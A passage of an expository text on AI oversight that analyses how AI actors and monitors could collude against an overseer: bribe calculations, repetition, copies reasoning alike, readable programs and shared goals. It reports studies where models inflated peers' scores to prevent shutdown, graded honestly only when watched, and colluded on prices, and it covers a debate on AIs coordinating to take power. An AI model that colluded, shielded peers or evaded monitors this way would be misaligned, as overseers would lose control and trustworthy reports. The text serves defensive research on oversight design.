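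- **Actor.** After an honest report, the actor loses 0.3² = 0.09 because of its bias and another 0.30 on average through its reward of −0.6a, for a payoff of −0.39. Under the agreement, its reward is −0.4a. It loses 0.042 and 0.238, for a payoff of −0.28. It gains about 0.11.
- **Overseer.** The threshold is 0.1 too high in 90% of cases and slightly too high in the rest. The overseer loses 0.009 + 0.0003, or about 0.009.

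When θ is above 0.9, the actor would gain 2(A − 1)(θ − 0.9) by breaking its promise and taking the extreme. This gain is at most 0.16, and it averages 0.008 over all cases.

| Change from honest reporting | Promise kept | No promise |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | +0.010 | −0.046 |
| Actor | +0.110 | +0.118 |
| Overseer | −0.009 | −0.081 |

The last column shows that the pair doesn't need the promise. If the actor remains free to take the extreme, it gains 0.118 from the false report, so it can pay the monitor 0.05 in advance and still benefit. This bribe hurts the overseer much more than the agreement with a promise does.

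### Whether a better menu can restore honesty

Most of the actor's gain comes from its reward, because a schedule that corrects for a smaller bias also subtracts less from the reward at each threshold. The overseer can remove this advantage by adding b̂ to every finite reward in the schedule for b̂. The reward for ordinary thresholds becomes −2b̂(a − ½), which averages zero after a true report, whatever the bias. The added constant doesn't affect the actor's choice of threshold once the monitor has picked a schedule, and the monitor cares only about the threshold, so Proposition 10 still holds.

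With the new menu, the actor gains 0.1 less from the false report. The simple bribe fails because the actor's gain is now 0.018, less than the monitor's loss of 0.046. It also fails for any other misreport of up to 1 in either direction. But if the actor keeps its promise, both still gain about 0.01, so the overseer is relying on the actor to break it. If nothing enforces the promise, the extra 0.008 the actor gains by breaking it is enough of a temptation, and a monitor that expects the actor to take the extreme will report honestly.

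The overseer could increase the temptation by making the extreme more extreme. With A = 5, the temptation would be worth 0.04 on average. However, the overseer would then lose about 1.65, instead of 0.081, from an honest misreading of the actor's bias by 0.1.

If the agreement is binding and the two AIs can pay each other, no menu can secure the right threshold in every case. Suppose the actor's bias could be either b or b′:

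1. To make the pair choose θ, the reward has to correct for both members' biases. It must fall by 2(b + w) per unit of threshold in one case and by 2(b′ + w) in the other.
2. In either case, the pair could pick the wrong schedule and still choose θ. To make neither swap profitable, the two schedules must pay the same on average.
3. But then a pair that picks the wrong schedule can also move the threshold slightly in the direction it prefers. Because the schedule corrects for the wrong bias, this move is profitable.

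This argument covers rewards that depend only on the threshold. An overseer that sometimes investigates and learns the right threshold can also penalise the pair for missing it. To deter the 0.1 misreport by investigating 2% of cases, it would need a penalty of about 6 with the original menu and about 1 with the adjusted one. Larger misreports can gain the pair more, so the overseer would have to base the penalty on the largest misreport the menu allows.

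## What would hold an agreement between AIs together

An agreement to deceive the overseer matters only if its members keep it, and no court will enforce it. Some agreements need no enforcement because no member gains by breaking them alone. In the paid majority vote, for example, three monitors that always say "safe" are in equilibrium. Other agreements give each member a reason to cheat. In the peer-scoring example, two monitors that always report H ("nothing found") get 7/9 each, more than the 2/3 they average when honest. But either could score 1 by reporting L ("flaw found") while the other reports H. If both report L, each scores −1.

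Four things could outweigh this temptation: the prospect of meeting again, similar reasoning, code that the other AI can read, or a shared goal. The calculations below that use these scores are not from the literature.

### Meeting again

If two AIs deal with each other repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating once the other cheats. Whether the threat works depends on the *discount factor* δ, the weight an AI puts on the next round compared with this one. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, study two sellers that charge a high price until one of them undercuts the other, then compete forever. Let C be a seller's profit per round from colluding, D its profit from undercutting a partner that still colludes, and N its profit when both compete. Collusion lasts if, for both sellers,

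δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

Cheating gains a seller D − C once and costs it C − N in every later round.

The same reasoning applies to larger markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers in which each earns 0.20 per round by colluding, 0.34 by undercutting the rest and 0.08 by competing. The threshold is 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. A seller with δ = 0.5 expects 0.40 in total from keeping the agreement and 0.42 from breaking it. With δ = 0.9, it expects 2.00 from keeping it and 1.06 from breaking it.

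Sellers need more patience if cheating can go unnoticed. If a partner detects it with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' threshold becomes

(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

With Lee's profits, the threshold rises to 0.70 when ρ is one half and to 0.92 when ρ is one tenth.

For the two monitors, C = 7/9, D = 1 and N = 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. Multiplying every score by Λ doesn't change the threshold, because the temptation and the punishment are both multiplied by Λ.

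The monitors can also use a harsher threat. Peer scoring has a bad equilibrium in which one monitor always reports H and scores 1/9, while the other always reports L and scores 1. If they agree that a cheat will get the worse role from then on, the threshold falls to 1/4. This threat works even if the monitors know they will meet only twice. They can agree to hide flaws in the first round and report honestly in the second, unless one of them cheats in the first, in which case the cheat gets the worse role in the second. Cheating then gains a monitor 2/9 in the first round but loses it 5/9 in the second.

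When the overseer runs a mechanism repeatedly, the relevant concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole series of rounds. Honest play in every round remains an equilibrium, so the mechanism still achieves partial implementation. It may no longer achieve full implementation, because a mechanism with no bad equilibrium when run once can have many when run every day. Subgame perfection still rules out collusion if a single round has only one equilibrium and everyone knows which round is the last. If a single round also has bad equilibria, monitors can use them as threats to enforce collusion, which gives the overseer a further reason to remove them. Debate is less vulnerable to repetition. If the debaters have no outside stakes and value the future equally, their payoffs still add up to a constant, so they can't both gain from an agreement however often they meet.

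### Copies that choose alike

Two instances of one model that receive the same input will often give the same answer. A monitor that takes this into account may conclude that its copy will choose whatever it chooses. By that reasoning, it can't cheat its copy by reporting L alone, so always reporting H is its best choice, even in a single round without communication.

The copies don't have to be perfectly alike. Suppose both monitors have been hiding flaws, and one considers becoming honest. It will average 5/6 if its partner keeps hiding them and 2/3 if its partner switches too, compared with 7/9 if it continues to hide flaws. It therefore does better to continue if the chance that its partner will switch with it is more than one in three.

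Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about a copy's choice. The overseer only needs to know whether its monitors behave this way. If they do, it should treat the copies as a single player that picks one policy for all of them, and ask which policy gives that player the highest payoff.

Guarantees that depend on one monitor deviating alone are weaker when the monitors are copies of each other. This affects peer scoring and Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism with 1,000 reports. The mechanism relies on each of two dishonest monitors wanting to start lying slightly later than the other, but copies would start at the same point. Two-prover proofs still work because they already allow for any joint plan. If each monitor would gain 100 units from approval, a rule that pays 101 to every monitor that produces a failing test also still works.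 Three copies that all produce the test get 101 each, compared with 100 each if they stay silent.

### Programs that read each other

Software can also make promises that people can't. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Each of the two monitors could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, always report H. Otherwise, always report L.*

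If both do, each scores 7/9. A monitor that submits anything else can score at most 1/9, because its partner then always reports L. The agreement therefore holds in a single round. Tennenholtz showed that program equilibria can support essentially any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents.

Cooperation that requires identical programs is fragile, since one changed character would end it. Later work uses weaker tests. For example, a program can cooperate if it finds a proof that the other program will. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed that agents can cooperate even if all they see is a single number measuring how similar they are.

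A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, and it can include threats that subgame perfection would rule out. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, warns that subgame perfection may be too narrow when AIs can credibly signal commitment. In the mechanism where a monitor may challenge an actor's report, for example, the monitor challenges a false report because it expects the actor to pay for approval rather than take the coin toss. But if the monitor can read a commitment by the actor to take the coin toss after every challenge, the monitor would lose 9 by challenging. It therefore stays silent, and the actor gets the full 14 from approval.

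This is harder with neural networks than with short programs. Two AIs can easily check whether their weights are identical, but predicting what a different model will do from its weights is much harder. Each must also be sure that the program it has read is the one that will run. The overseer can usually prevent them from reading each other's weights and from checking which program will run. UK AISI leaves open how much of an agent's workings other agents or people should be able to see to promote cooperation or prevent collusion.

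### A shared goal

Monitors that share a goal and value it above any reward have no reason to cheat one another. Their best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium, because a monitor that hurts the group by departing from the plan also hurts itself. The monitors still have to find the plan, but nothing needs to enforce it after that. Rewards that set monitors against each other lose their effect unless they are larger than the monitors' stake in the goal. Two-prover proofs and the overseer's own investigations don't rely on rivalry between monitors.

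Such a goal can appear without anyone assigning it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown. In one test, described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a critic model graded a peer, and the score determined whether the peer would stay in service. The prompt never mentioned protecting the peer. All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected it by inflating its score or by other misconduct. They did so more often when the peer had cooperated with them before, and the highest rate was 99%. Some critics graded accurately only when they believed people were watching.

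A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed both the behaviour and the effect of past cooperation in five of these models. It found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal. That is evidence against a special solidarity among AIs, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because a monitor that is reluctant to harm a colleague has an outside stake in its report, whatever the reason for its reluctance. In one family of models, larger versions generally protected their peers less, though the trend was uneven.

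### Collusion between models in markets

Researchers have measured collusion between language models most closely in simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues ran a pricing game with open-source DeepSeek models, ten times for each set of conditions. The sellers could not talk to each other and were told in the prompt how patient to be. The table compares their prices with those that competition would produce.

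| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two patient models, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Two patient models, one less than half the other's size | 21% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, but did not end it. Prices stayed 10% above the competitive level even when one seller was short-sighted, although in theory such a seller should break any agreement.

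Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, because the markup fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. But they measured every markup against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates that the competitive price in the same market with four sellers is 1.33. Measured against that price, the four sellers' markup was about 23%, almost the same as for two. By the same calculation, the five sellers' prices were about 15% above the competitive price for five, although they never settled.

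Collusion was more robust with a more capable model. In five runs per condition, two patient copies of GPT-5-mini priced 57% above the competitive level. The markup was still 36% when one copy was short-sighted and 42% when only one had access to past prices.

Lee tested small models from four providers with their reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, again without communication. When all four sellers in a market were copies of one model, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and none for GPT. The GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they were competing.

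These markets don't fit the theory of punishment well. After the first 30 rounds, Claude sellers cut their prices in response to a new undercut only 18% of the time, and Gemini sellers 22%. DeepSeek sellers priced slightly below Gemini's and took a larger share of the profit for the rest of the game. High prices seem to have lasted because most sellers stopped experimenting, not because retaliation deterred them. An overseer therefore can't assume that collusion will collapse when the incentives to cheat look strong enough.

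Developers could also strengthen collusion unintentionally. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that pricing agents with automatically improved prompts colluded more steadily, and that the behaviour carried over to markets they had not seen. An overseer that tunes its monitors' prompts to raise their rewards might similarly strengthen collusion among them.

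### Instructions and sanctions

An overseer might tell its AIs not to collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Two AI firms each made the same two products. They could collude by dividing the market, each largely leaving one product to the other. The experiment covered three models and the three pairings of different models, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

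| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average severity, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.1 |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.0 |
| Public rules with automatic sanctions | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The ban made no reliable difference, and average severity rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when both firms used GPT-5 Mini. Under the third set of rules, a program monitored each firm's output and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base the design on the condition that the expected sanction must at least equal the gain from collusion, which is the inequality qP ≥ G for random investigations.

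The improvement may look larger than it was. The same signs of market division triggered the sanctions and defined the severity scale, and the firms received notices of what the program was monitoring, so they may partly have learned to avoid the pattern it measured. Total profits fell by only 16%, and some of that drop was probably the fines. The program also had access to every firm's output, while an overseer of code reviews can't directly observe whether a report is true.

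Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result from instructions. When they told two patient copies of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the sellers' costs. The two studies used different games and wording, so the effect of an instruction evidently depends on the setting. An overseer would have to test its own instruction, preferably on cases where it knows the truth.

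### Would much more capable AIs cooperate?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that safety researchers were neglecting promising designs because they assumed that superintelligent AIs would always collude. In his view, collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, know that these conditions hold, and have a plan that can survive some defections. An overseer can create the opposite conditions by using many different AIs, limiting communication between them, giving them single decisions without memory of earlier ones, and including critics whose task is to expose errors. If a deception requires every critic to stay silent, a single critic can defeat it by speaking up. Drexler claimed only that some arrangement of this kind would work, so an example of one that fails does not refute him.

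Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that designers shouldn't expect to outwit twenty AIs far more intelligent than themselves. If all twenty would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, they have a strong reason to find a way to cooperate, including ways the designers haven't thought of. For instance, each could model the others and cooperate with those it expects to reciprocate. This is similar to a program equilibrium, except that the AIs predict one another's behavior instead of reading one another's code.

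Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answered that AIs with narrow, time-limited tasks could still excel at engineering, planning and adversarial testing, and that people could use them to build strong defences in advance. He also denied that a highly capable system must have goals of its own that would give it a reason to collude.

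*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes the idea of rewarding AIs for exposing each other. In its analogy, children govern a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The danger is greatest when the overseer is close to building an AI that shares human aims, because the other AIs would never get another chance at power.

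The treasure-chest argument is a strong objection to every scheme based on rewards. Such schemes work only if the overseer can still reward and punish. If a coalition can remove the overseer, the gain from collusion is very large and the expected penalty is close to zero.

But repetition can't easily sustain an agreement to seize power in a single, decisive move, because a member that betrays the others at that moment may never have to face them again. The AIs would need a shared goal or some way to be confident about what the others will do. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AIs can predict one another better than the overseer can predict them or prevent them from learning about each other. Drexler's case also requires that the overseer can maintain the conditions he lists. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doubts this, and points out that models can already exchange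 hidden messages even when their developers trained them separately.

The market experiments give each side some support. Patience and information affected collusion, as Drexler would expect, but GPT-5-mini kept more of its markup than the weaker DeepSeek model under the same obstacles. None of these models could threaten the people running the experiments, so the results provide little evidence about the situation that worries Yudkowsky most.

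### Measures that weaken agreements

For ordinary monitors, an overseer can choose measures according to what might hold an agreement together.

| Measure | Against repetition | Against similar reasoning | Against readable code | Against a shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model families | Little effect | Helps if they reason differently | Makes prediction harder | Helps if their goals differ |
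| No shared memory | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reward for the first to report | Helps if large enough | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Anonymous, one-off encounters | Helps | No effect | Helps if they hide the code | No effect |

Using models from different families does not reliably prevent collusion. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets captured an average of 31% of the possible extra profit, compared with 40% for single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers were the most collusive, at 92%. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than its single-model counterparts. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched ones. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a language model paired with an entirely different kind of algorithm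 never settled into stable collusion, which suggests that the systems must differ in more than their developer.

UK AISI asks how precisely to define independence for protocols that rely on independent models. Different mechanisms seem to need different definitions. Peer scoring needs monitors that can change their reports separately. A two-prover proof needs copies that can't learn each other's questions, and debate needs opponents that gain from each other's losses. A majority vote needs models whose errors don't coincide. Two models from different companies might meet none of these requirements, and two separated copies of one model can meet the one for a two-prover proof.

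A monitor can't punish its partner for breaking an agreement if it can't remember or look up what the partner did last time. But memory also helps monitors catch an actor that spreads a harmful change over several submissions that look innocent separately. A compromise is to give monitors the history of the code but not one another's past reports.

Competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, cite MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European truck cartel it belonged to. They suggest similar rewards for AIs that report collusion, with larger ones for earlier reports.

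A reward for reporting has to make up for the future gains from collusion. In Lee's market, a seller with δ = 0.95 that breaks the agreement gains 0.14 at once and loses later profits worth 2.28, so the reward would have to exceed 2.14, which is more than ten rounds of collusive profit.

Paying only the first monitor to report can backfire when the monitors are copies. Suppose again that three monitors each gain 100 units if a harmful change goes through, and each could produce a failing test. If the overseer pays 101 units only to the first that does so, a monitor acting alone should report. But three copies that all report at once can expect only about 34 units each, so they do better by staying silent. Paying each of them 101 units fixes this, but it also increases the incentive to plant flaws and then report them. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might similarly take turns colluding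 and confessing to collect the rewards. They also warn of false reports and of retaliation against informers. The overseer can address false reports by requiring a test it can run, but this doesn't solve the other problems.

The overseer can make an agreement to hide flaws harder to sustain by drawing monitors from a large pool and hiding their identities. Suppose each monitor in a pool of 20 gets a random partner for every review and can punish only a partner that broke the agreement with it. It would meet that partner again in about one review in 19, which raises the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement from 0.67 to 0.97. If the monitors can't recognise each other at all, they can't single out the one that cheated, but they could still punish everyone after seeing one monitor cheat. The overseer should therefore also hide each monitor's report from the rest of the pool.

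*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing model identities from everything that supervising models read, to stop them protecting their peers. But models protected their peers more after earlier cooperation, and the replication found about as much protection for humans as for AIs. This suggests that hiding past dealings matters more than hiding whether the monitor is judging a human or an AI. The overseer can check whether monitors protect their peers by giving them work that it already knows to be harmful, telling some of them that a bad report will lead to the actor's shutdown, and comparing their reports with those of monitors that weren't told this.
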